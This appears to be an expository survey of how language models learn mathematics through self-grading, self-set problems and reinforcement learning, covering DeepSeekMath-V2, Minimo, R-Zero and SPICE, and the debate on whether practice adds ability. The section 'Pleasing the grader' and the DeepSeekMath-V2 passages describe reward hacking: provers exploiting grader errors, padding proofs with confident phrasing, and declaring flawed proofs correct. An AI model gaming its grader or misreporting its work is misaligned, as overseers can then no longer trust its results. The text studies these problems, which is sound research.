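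A model can be trained to grade solutions. V-STaR, an early example, trained its grader using the wrong solutions that STaR throws away, and the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports accuracy gains of 4% to 17%. DeepSeekMath-V2 grades whole proofs written in prose, and alternates between training the grader and training the model that writes the proofs.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs. A language model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The team then used reinforcement learning to train a grader to list a proof's faults and score it. The reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the grader's.

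Under this reward, a grader that correctly gives a bad proof 0 receives full marks even if the fault it names does not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second grader, again starting from mathematicians' scores, to check whether the faults named in the first one's reports are real and justify the score. The first grader's reward then became the product of its accuracy and the quality of its report, so a report with an invented fault could no longer receive full reward. The second grader's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the first grader's scores. This rise may overstate the improvement, because a model trained to satisfy a checker will usually get better ratings from that checker.

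The prover learned from the grader's scores. It also had to grade its own proof, because otherwise it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the grader could easily find flaws. Provided the format was right, its reward was

R = 0.76 · (score of the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the self-assessment) · (quality of the self-assessment)

If a proof deserves 0 and the prover gives it a perfect score, the prover earns nothing because its self-grade has an accuracy of 0. If it instead grades the proof 0 and correctly explains what went wrong, it earns 0.24. A correct proof that it recognises as correct earns 1. The prover therefore earns a higher reward for reporting an error than for hiding it, and the highest for fixing the error before submitting the proof.

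As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and took mathematicians longer to find. Shao and colleagues automated this work by having the grader examine each new proof many times. The second grader then checked every reported fault, which is easier than finding one. If it confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score as its label. If it confirmed no faults, the proof was labelled correct. Unclear cases went to people or were discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the mathematicians completely, and its labels agreed well with expert opinion in spot checks.

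For the hardest contest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 gradings. It then revised the best proofs to fix the faults it had found, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 gradings. Mathematicians marked the final proofs.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
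| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The third is 118 out of 120, and the best human contestant that year scored 90. All three contests were over before DeepSeek released the model, so its training data may have included some of the solutions. The paper also reports that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but DeepSeek's own grader marked the answers, so that comparison deserves less weight.

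The model seems to have graded its own work accurately. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 gradings, and when the model failed a problem, it usually identified what was wrong with its proof. But it learned this standard from mathematicians, who scored both proofs and reports on proofs before the loop ran by itself.

### Pleasing the grader

If a grader makes mistakes, the learner can earn a reward either by solving the problem or by finding an attempt that the grader wrongly accepts. Researchers call the second reward hacking. It can happen without any intention to deceive, because training makes whatever earned the reward more likely.

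Grading errors are most dangerous on hard problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader accepts every correct proof and 2% of the wrong ones. On a problem that the prover solves half the time, only about 2% of the accepted proofs are wrong. On a problem that it solves once in a hundred attempts, about two thirds of them are wrong, and the prover trains on them. If the wrong proofs share a feature, such as a confident "it is easy to see that" at the difficult step, the prover learns to write that, and the grader starts accepting more than 2% of its wrong proofs.

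Grading twice would help if the mistakes in the two gradings were independent. Only 0.04% of wrong proofs would then pass both, and about 4% of the accepted proofs on the hard problem would be wrong. But when one model grades the same proof 64 times, its mistakes are not independent. A proof containing a fallacy that the model cannot detect will pass all 64 gradings. In DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labelling, it would then enter the grader's next round of training as an example of a correct proof.

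Guo and colleagues avoided trained graders for R1's mathematics because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders during long training runs. They judged that retraining the grader to keep up would take too much computing and complicate the process. For qualities that no rule can check, such as helpfulness, they used a trained scoring model, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

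DeepSeekMath-V2 is evidence that retraining the grader can hold the problem off, at least in contest mathematics. Mathematicians marked the final proofs and largely agreed with the grader. They could mark them because contest proofs are short and the problems have known solutions. Shao and colleagues want to use self-grading on open problems, where a mistake shared by the prover and the grader could go unnoticed for much longer.

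## Letting the system set its own problems

A textbook may have a few hundred exercises, and a system that practises on them soon uses them up. Even AlphaProof's 80 million statements nearly ran out. To keep improving, a system needs new problems, which it could try writing itself.

A program could produce new sums forever, each with a definite answer, but useful problems are harder to write. A useful problem is hard enough to teach the learner something, and its solution helps with other problems or matters to somebody. A program can measure difficulty by letting the learner try the problem. Nobody has a good formula for whether the solution will matter, which is partly why Szegedy wanted machines to start from human texts.

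### Lenat's Automated Mathematician

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote a program at Stanford that chose its own mathematical tasks. AM, short for Automated Mathematician, looked for interesting concepts and conjectures but did not prove theorems. Each concept was a short program in the language Lisp. One tested whether two lists had the same length, which Lenat interpreted as equality of numbers. Another produced a list whose length was the product of the lengths of two other lists, which he interpreted as multiplication.

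AM kept a prioritised list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it, and always worked on the top one. It followed hundreds of Lenat's rules of thumb for carrying out tasks and adding new ones. One rule was to look at extreme cases, and AM arrived at the primes by looking for numbers with unusually few divisors. It also arrived at unique factorisation, the fact that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It evaluated such conjectures by trying examples.

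AM then stopped producing good ideas. Lenat argued that his rules suited sets and simple arithmetic but were little help with the newer concepts, and that AM could not write new rules. His next program, Eurisko, searched for rules as well as concepts.

In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned how much AM had discovered by itself. Some of the published rules relied on phrases such as "structurally similar" that Lenat had not defined, and much of the work may therefore have happened in code he had not explained. Another rule raised the priority of anything the user had recently mentioned, which let the user steer the program. In a paper with John Seely Brown, Lenat conceded that any system generating enough short Lisp programs will produce some that an observer can read as sophisticated mathematics. He found this interesting in itself, and proposed looking for other languages in which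 short random programs are often useful. But it also means that AM, like ALEX, owed part of its success to its author's choices.

Simon Colton's HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, forms theories by searching for sequences of numbers. In an extension called HRL, several "student" programs make inferences and send the most interesting ones to a "teacher" program, which arranges a discussion. One student produced the conjecture that all even numbers are sums of two primes, another found that 2 is an exception, and HRL corrected the conjecture. Programs like these rate ideas on qualities such as novelty, surprise and simplicity. A person has to choose the formula for each quality and its weight.

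### Rewarding a good question

Most recent systems avoid these formulas by measuring only difficulty. A proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. The proposer and solver may be two models or one model in two roles. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, p. A simple choice of reward is p(1 − p).

| Success rate p | Reward p(1 − p) | Chance that eight attempts all get the same result |
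|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 66% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 66% |

A problem that the solver gets right half the time gives the proposer about five times as much reward as one it gets right 5% or 95% of the time. The last column shows why this makes sense, since a solver trained with GRPO learns nothing from eight attempts that are all right or all wrong.

The formula doesn't measure whether a problem is worth solving, though. If a model multiplies six-digit numbers correctly half the time, a proposer can earn the full reward by repeatedly posing such multiplications.

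### Starting from the axioms

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, the system that relied least on human text. Minimo starts as an untrained language model with random parameters and learns from axioms alone. The researchers give it the axioms of either propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. An untrained model would normally write gibberish, so a program works out which symbols could come next in a well-formed statement, and the model chooses among those. Its first conjectures are well-formed as a result, but many are false.

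In each of five rounds, Minimo wrote 200 conjectures, searched for proofs and trained on the results. At first it proved only 10–20% of the conjectures. To learn from the failures, it collected other statements proved along the way in each search. For example, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 fails, but may derive 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as the goal, and trains on both the statement and its proof.

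Minimo labels a theorem "hard" if its proof is among the 10% to which the current model assigns the lowest probability. The model learns to write statements that fit a given label, so in the next round it can aim for hard ones, and the standard for "hard" rises as the model improves.

In group theory, the proofs of Minimo's own conjectures grew from an average of 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 steps to 9. Poesia and colleagues also tested it on 35 theorems from Stephen Kleene's logic textbook and ten levels of an online game that teaches Lean. Minimo had not trained on any of these, but it solved more of them as training continued. Only the final version proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable. When the researchers switched off learning from accidental proofs, the conjectures Minimo could prove became easy and stayed easy.

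So a system can teach itself on a small scale without reading any mathematics. But Minimo mostly made its conjectures harder by making them longer. One of its last conjectures was that if e = (g⁻¹)² then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the identity element of a group. The proof takes nine steps, and a mathematician would learn nothing from it.

Minimo also never adds the theorems it proves to its library for use in later proofs, so every proof starts from the axioms. Poesia and colleagues point out that such proofs can be exponentially longer than proofs that use earlier results.

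STP, which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma introduced in 2025, starts with a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Its proposer is given theorems that the prover has proved and writes new ones in Lean. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes the targets as theorems the current prover can barely prove. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), the prover attempts these and a fixed set of existing theorems, and learns by expert iteration. Lean's kernel checks every proof and rejects wrong ones, but *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that the new theorems tend to concentrate on a few topics even when the starting ones are varied, and that training can become unstable because the mix of problems keeps changing.

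### Practising without anyone else's problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model set itself problems about computer programs. Suppose a program doubles a number and adds 1, so that 4 gives 9. The model might have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives 9, or write the program after seeing several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python runs each program to find the right answer, and the system discards programs that crash or give different results when run twice. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

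The proposer is given some of its earlier problems and has to write a different one. Its reward is one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. After practice on self-made programming puzzles, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 27.5% to 38.4% on six mathematics tests. A version with extra training on code rose from 23.9% to 39.1%. Four similar models that had practised on human-written mathematics problems scored between 38.5% and 45.8%. The name "Absolute Zero" refers only to the practice problems, since the models had already been trained on an enormous amount of text.

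Training the proposer mattered less than the variety of the problems. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 36.0% on mathematics with an untrained proposer. It reached 33.1% without earlier problems to look at, and 32.0% when the only task was predicting outputs.

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea without Python. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes mathematics questions, and another, the solver, answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the answer key, as in TTRL. If a share p of the answers match the key, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for questions whose wording resembles others in the same batch. The solver then trains on questions where three to seven of its ten answers matched the key.

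The average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6% to 49.1% in three rounds, then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached its best score after one round. Without the penalty for similar wording, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 45.8%.

The answer keys got worse in the meantime. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer a sample of the questions and treated its answers as correct. By that standard, the vote was right on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The reward contributes to this because it is highest when only half the answers agree. That happens when a question is hard or badly worded, and in both cases the vote is less reliable. Huang told VentureBeat that this was a fundamental problem for systems that teach themselves, and called R-Zero a proof of concept.

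### Setting questions from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a machine that studies from a textbook and then tests itself. It gave a model 20,000 documents, some mathematical and some general. The model acts as proposer when it reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in it, and as solver when it tries to answer the question without seeing the passage. The answer key comes from the text instead of a vote, so a question can be hard to answer but easy to mark.

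One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. Later it generated a question about an imaginary planet with a moon the same size as ours, at a slightly different distance. The solver had to use proportions to find how far away a Sun-sized star must be for that moon to cover it exactly. The proposer had set the numbers so that the answer matched the Earth-Sun distance in the passage.

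Liu and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The mathematics column shows the average score on seven tests, and the other column also includes four tests of general reasoning.

| Practice | Mathematics | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 35.8% |
| R-Zero | 45.0% | 39.5% |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4% | 40.7% |
| SPICE, general documents | 44.4% | 41.7% |
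| SPICE, mathematical documents | 53.4% | 43.2% |
| SPICE, both | 50.6% | 44.9% |

In a separate comparison over all tests, SPICE raised the model's score from 35.8% to 43.9% with documents and to 40.7% without them, so about three of the eight points gained depended on the documents. For mathematics, using mathematical documents was clearly better than having the model practise by the other two methods, but using general documents was no better.

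The gains over the untrained model are less certain than the differences between trained models. Liu and colleagues report that the untrained model scored 72.6% on GSM8K, the school word problems, but Huang and colleagues measured 87.8% for the same model. The test conditions must have differed, and some of the improvement in the table may come from learning to present answers properly.

The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same documents with ordinary next-token prediction, which makes it hard to say how much the questions added to the reading. SPICE learned from short-answer questions about passages of web text, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could work through a textbook from start to finish, where later chapters depend on earlier ones and most of the exercises ask for proofs.

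Liu and colleagues also tried four rewards for the proposer in SPICE. Their own reward is highest at p = 50%, like p(1 − p), but falls more slowly near that peak. The threshold reward is 1 unless the solver always or never succeeds.

| Reward | At p = 5% | At p = 50% | At p = 95% | Score on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 40.7% |
| Threshold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 41.4% |
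| R-Zero | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 43.6% |
| SPICE | 0.13 | 1 | 0.13 | 44.9% |

The two rewards that favour problems of medium difficulty did best. Absolute Zero's reward is highest for problems that the solver nearly always fails, including questions with a wrong answer key. This does little harm when Python supplies the answers, but more when a model extracts them from a document.

Later systems also hide information from the solver. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes an optimisation problem as formulas, as a program and as a story. The solver sees only the story and has to reconstruct the formulas and the program. The system drops problems that the solver gets right in none or all of eight attempts. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-set questions to models that use a search engine.

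### How self-set problems go wrong

R-Zero's penalty catches questions with similar wording, but two questions can be worded differently and still require the same skill, such as working out how long two pipes take to fill a tank or how long two painters take to finish a wall. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a "diversity illusion". It also finds that proposers return to old kinds of problem in later rounds, because the penalty only compares questions within a batch. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that the problems stop changing in substance early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving, and that the usual word-based measures don't detect this. According to *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026), a few human-written examples delay the plateau but pull the questions towards the topics that people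 chose.

Problems can also become difficult in a useless way, even when a proof assistant checks every answer. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover on 3,323 theorems for much longer than earlier experiments. For each theorem the prover had not yet solved, a proposer wrote an easier, related one. When the proposer's reward depended only on the prover's success rate, more than 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the original theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The prover solved many of these theorems, but they helped it less with the original ones.

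Bailey and colleagues added a third role, a guide, which scores each new theorem for relevance to its target and for clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the reward for difficulty. With the guide, the theorems kept their normal form. The researchers estimated that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the originals, against 65.5% without the guide, a small difference given that their estimates can vary by about 1.1 points. Connecting the new theorems to unsolved ones mattered more. A proposer that ignored the targets and was rewarded only for difficulty did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning without self-set problems.

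Freezing the proposer, as AlphaProof does with its variants, helped at first, but the solver could soon solve every problem the proposer could write. The solver can also stall the loop. With one common training method, its attempts at any given problem became nearly identical, so it solved each problem either always or never, and the proposer stopped earning rewards.

The full system eventually solved more of the 3,323 theorems than a prover with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the smaller model, which had practised on those same theorems over millions of attempts. A more impressive result is that the system solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved.

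The guide's standards came partly from people. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems from a long trial run, noted their flaws, and instructed the guide to score theorems with those flaws lower. They think a fixed guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a good intermediate problem changes as the solver improves.

All these systems also need a way to tell whether an answer is right. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) points out that without one, the success rate has no clear meaning, so the proposer cannot aim for the right difficulty.

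### Has a program invented a useful concept?

AM's best-known concepts, such as the primes, were ancient. HR came closer to something new when it proposed the numbers that are divisible by the number of divisors they have, such as 12, which has six. Colton called them refactorable numbers and published a paper about them in 1999, but two mathematicians, Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper, had already defined them in 1990. HR had found a concept that people thought was worth a paper, though refactorable numbers are a curiosity and not a tool that mathematicians rely on.

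The newer systems in this section do not really try to invent definitions. They write problems in a vocabulary that people gave them, and they are rewarded for problems, not definitions. Minimo could not keep a good definition even if it produced one.

One could score a new concept or lemma by how much work it saves. If a lemma takes 20 steps to prove and shortens each of ten other proofs by 15 steps, it saves 130 steps. But the score depends on which proofs one counts. A lemma about multiplying by the identity element would save Minimo many steps on its own padded conjectures but save a mathematician almost none. If the score counts only theorems that mathematicians care about, people are again judging what matters. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes an attempt to have a machine learn that judgement.

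## Whether practice adds ability or brings out what reading gave

All of these loops can raise test scores, some by a great deal. A score can rise because a model has learned new mathematics, or because it now makes better use of what it had read. One argument holds that only the second is possible:

1. A system that practises alone trains only on its own output.
2. It computes that output from what it already contains, and that came from its texts.
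3. Computation cannot create information.
4. So practice cannot teach a system anything that its texts did not contain.

The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, gives the third premise some support. It implies that a model computed only from an older model holds no more information about the textbook than the older one did. For some kinds of knowledge this is exactly right. For example, a model that has never read who proved a theorem will not learn it by doing exercises.

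### Facts and consequences

Theorems, unlike names and dates, follow from axioms. In the seventeenth century Marin Mersenne claimed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. The number itself determines its factors, so finding them required no outside facts, but Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays searching for them.

The usual measures of information don't count that work. For example, the Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program could print every theorem that follows from a given set of axioms, if it ran forever. By this measure, all the theorems together contain hardly more information than the axioms, so the measure can't capture what people mean when they ask whether a machine has learned mathematics.

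In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero, which learned from only the rules of a game and a training method, both short to write down. The finished network is large and plays better than any person, yet the usual measures of information imply that it learned almost nothing. They trace this problem to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power.

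Their alternative, epiplexity, depends on how much computing the observer can do. Among all the programs that run within that limit, take the program P that minimises

(length of P) + (bits needed to specify the data, given P)

The length of P is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that this observer can learn from it. The second term covers whatever looks random to the observer. The area between the model's penalty curve during training and the curve's final level gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. Suppose the penalty starts at 3 bits per token, falls in a straight line to 2 over a million tokens, and stays there. The area is ½ × 1 × 1,000,000, or 500,000 bits. The curve never falls on random digits and falls almost at once on one endlessly repeated sentence, so both have an epiplexity near zero.

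By this measure, computation can create information. A simple rule that runs for a long time may produce patterns worth learning for an observer who cannot rerun it. The third premise therefore holds only for an observer who could have worked everything out. Epiplexity doesn't measure usefulness, though, and Finzi and colleagues warn that a model may extract a lot of structure irrelevant to a particular task.

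Minimo was already a small counterexample to the argument's conclusion. It had read no mathematics, yet it learned through practice to prove theorems from a logic textbook. So the argument doesn't hold in general, although practice might still add very little to a model that has read most of the mathematics on the web.

### What the verifier adds

The first premise is wrong about most of these systems, because their training also depends on a verifier. The verifier's contribution is small, however. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a verdict of right or wrong carries on average

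H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.08 when p is 1%. The 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training therefore supplied at most 5.3 million bits of verdicts, or two thirds of a megabyte, to a model that had read trillions of tokens. So few bits cannot have spelled out much mathematics. They could only help to select among things the model was able to write.

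Without any selection, the pessimistic argument is closer to the truth. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and others described how models deteriorate when each generation trains on the unfiltered output of the last, which they called model collapse. Rare things disappear first. Suppose one text in a thousand uses a certain proof technique. A random sample of 1,000 texts will leave it out 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample gets no example of it.

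Shumailov's group found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data in the mix. Matthias Gerstgrasser and others soon reported that errors stopped growing if machine-written text was added to the original data instead of replacing it. Another remedy is to filter the output. AlphaProof uses both remedies, with the kernel checking its proofs and human-written data making up a tenth of its training mix. But filtering out wrong answers does not bring back rare correct ones, which can also disappear during practice.

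### Counting the problems a model can solve

If practice only brings out what reading gave, the model should have been able to solve the same problems beforehand, just less often. One can test this by giving the base model many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

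pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate p | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 92.4% |
| 30% | 30% | over 99.99% |

A thirtyfold advantage on the first attempt nearly disappears by the 256th. When results are averaged over several problems, the advantage can even reverse. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time, and practice raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to zero. The model's average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 40%, while its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

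*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families with versions that had practised by reinforcement learning, on six mathematics tests. The practised models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the base models repeatedly overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of practice problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

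With so many attempts, some successes may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the written reasoning on problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The model had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME. The samples are small, but they make guessing an unlikely explanation for most of the result.

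The researchers also checked how unlikely the practised model's solutions were under the base model, using perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per token. On the only two problems they checked, the base model gave these solutions about the same perplexity as the more predictable of its own.

Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. In these tests, reading better solutions, unlike practice, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

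### Problems at the edge

One reply is that the practice runs were too short or used the wrong problems. Mingjie Liu and others argued in 2025, in their paper on the ProRL method, that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. Such a claim is hard to check when nobody knows exactly what the base model has read.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed that uncertainty by controlling everything their models read. They trained small models, with 100 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems that each needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The models then practised on problems of various lengths, and an attempt counted as correct only if every step was right.

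Practice never raised pass@128 on problems of 2 to 10 operations, where the base model already scored close to the maximum. Practice on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost always failed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier studies disagreed because they tested different parts of the range. Yue and colleagues had mostly used tests of material that the base models' reading had covered well.

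In a second experiment, the models read problems of up to 20 operations in one kind of story, such as animals in a zoo, but at most a few two-operation problems in another kind, such as teachers in a school. They then practised on both kinds. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the reading or less, practice did not teach the models to solve it. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve even its 20-operation problems, though they had read only two-operation problems of that kind before practising.

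Work from 2026 on larger models fits this picture fairly well:

- *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a base model with a trillion parameters. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that practice raised pass@32 when it began straight from a pretraining checkpoint. If the model had first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, practice lowered pass@32 slightly.
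- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes falling pass@256 to continued training on problems the model already solves. When only the hardest group of problems contributed updates, pass@256 rose above the base model's.
- *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves rarely but not never.

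A model can easily lose the ability to solve problems it rarely gets right. If it solves a problem 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts in each round, about 85% of the rounds contain no success to learn from. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same parameters.

*Ring-Zero* goes further and calls the knowledge from pretraining a "rigid upper bound" on what practice can achieve. Its experiments do not test this, because none of them removed a concept from the pretraining text to see whether practice could recover it. The word-problem experiment did something similar, but it changed the vocabulary rather than removing a mathematical idea.

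Claims that practice lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before need care. Suppose a base model solves a problem 0.2% of the time. About 60% of the time, it will fail all of its first 256 attempts, and a researcher may record the problem as unsolvable. With no practice, the same model would still have about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in another 256 attempts, and this would look like a new ability.

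*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) corrects for such luck by subtracting the problems that only the base model solves. It compares 20 released models with the models they started from, using eight attempts per problem, and splits each change in pass@1 into three parts. "Finishing" is the gain from answering before the token limit. "Reliability" is the gain from being right more often after finishing. "Reach" is the gain from problems that the starting model finished in all eight attempts but never got right.

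On physics problems, at the token limits used in training, the average gains were 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the practised model had solved, and only about five (3.5%) held up. The small figure for reach is more informative because eight failures are a lenient standard for "unsolved". A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail eight times in a row 92% of the time.

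ProRL v2, a later version of the method, was among the 20. At its training limit, its whole gain on physics came from finishing more answers. But all 20 models were trained from ones that had already been distilled from stronger models or otherwise taught to reason at length, so most of the easy gains may already have been made. Yang's comparison is therefore weaker evidence about practice that begins from a raw base model.

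### Longer problems from familiar steps

Even if practice adds no new steps and only makes the model more reliable at steps it already takes occasionally, it can make a very large difference on long problems. In the earlier expert iteration example, practice raised the chance of a right choice from 30% to 80%. If a proof needs 20 such choices, the chance of getting them all right rises from 0.3²⁰, about one in 29 billion, to 0.8²⁰, about 1.2%. With 256 attempts, the model would almost certainly fail before practice, but would succeed 95% of the time after practice.

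A model should count as able to write a proof only if it can find it in a feasible number of attempts. The old model could already write the proof in the weaker sense that the proof had a probability above zero, but Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a solution with enough attempts. By the stricter standard, improvements in reliability can become new abilities as problems get longer, provided that the model stays reliable on the longer ones.

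There is some evidence that practice adds ability. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5, 7 and a target of 22, the answer is 3 × 5 + 7. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and puzzles whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure, though some lopsided structures stayed hard. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that the answer to one is needed in the other. After practice on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after practice on single problems.

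*OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made models much better at individual skills but did not help when a problem combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a different strategy from the one practised.

Practice can extend a familiar method to longer problems, but in these experiments it rarely produced a new method. Extending a method matters in mathematics, because every formal proof is built by applying a few rules of inference many times.

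### Rewards drawn at random

Some evidence that practice brings out existing ability comes from models that improved without useful feedback. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with deliberately bad rewards. This is a different Shao from the one on the DeepSeek papers. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

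| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing, as a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The bad rewards helped Llama and OLMo models little, and sometimes made them worse. They also helped Qwen much less on AIME 2025, whose questions appeared after all these models had completed their initial training on text. On that test, the bad rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

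Random rewards can have an effect because GRPO limits each update. With a typical setting, the limit applies once a token's probability falls below 80% or rises above 120% of its old value. For a token that starts at 50%, those thresholds are 40% and 60%. But a token that starts at 85% would have to reach 102% to pass the upper threshold, which is impossible, so the limit applies only to decreases. Random updates therefore tend to make the model's most likely choices even more likely.

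Shao and colleagues think that training on bad rewards strengthened a useful habit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its working, although it cannot run the code. Before this training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, against 28.0% of the others. Afterwards, about 90% or more contained code. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have lifted the overall score by about 8 points, leaving more than half of the 21.4-point gain unexplained.

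Contamination probably explains some of the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of them word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. On a set of newer problems, neither model completed any. Much of the remaining gain came from format, because the prompt used a chat layout the base model had not learned, which made its starting score artificially low.

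Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic expressions that could not have been in anyone's training data. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems, random rewards did not, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. Because answers often ran to many decimal places, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. After training with this reward, Qwen's average attempt scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. This is evidence that practice with real feedback can add ability, though 16 attempts are far fewer than the 256 in the earlier comparisons.

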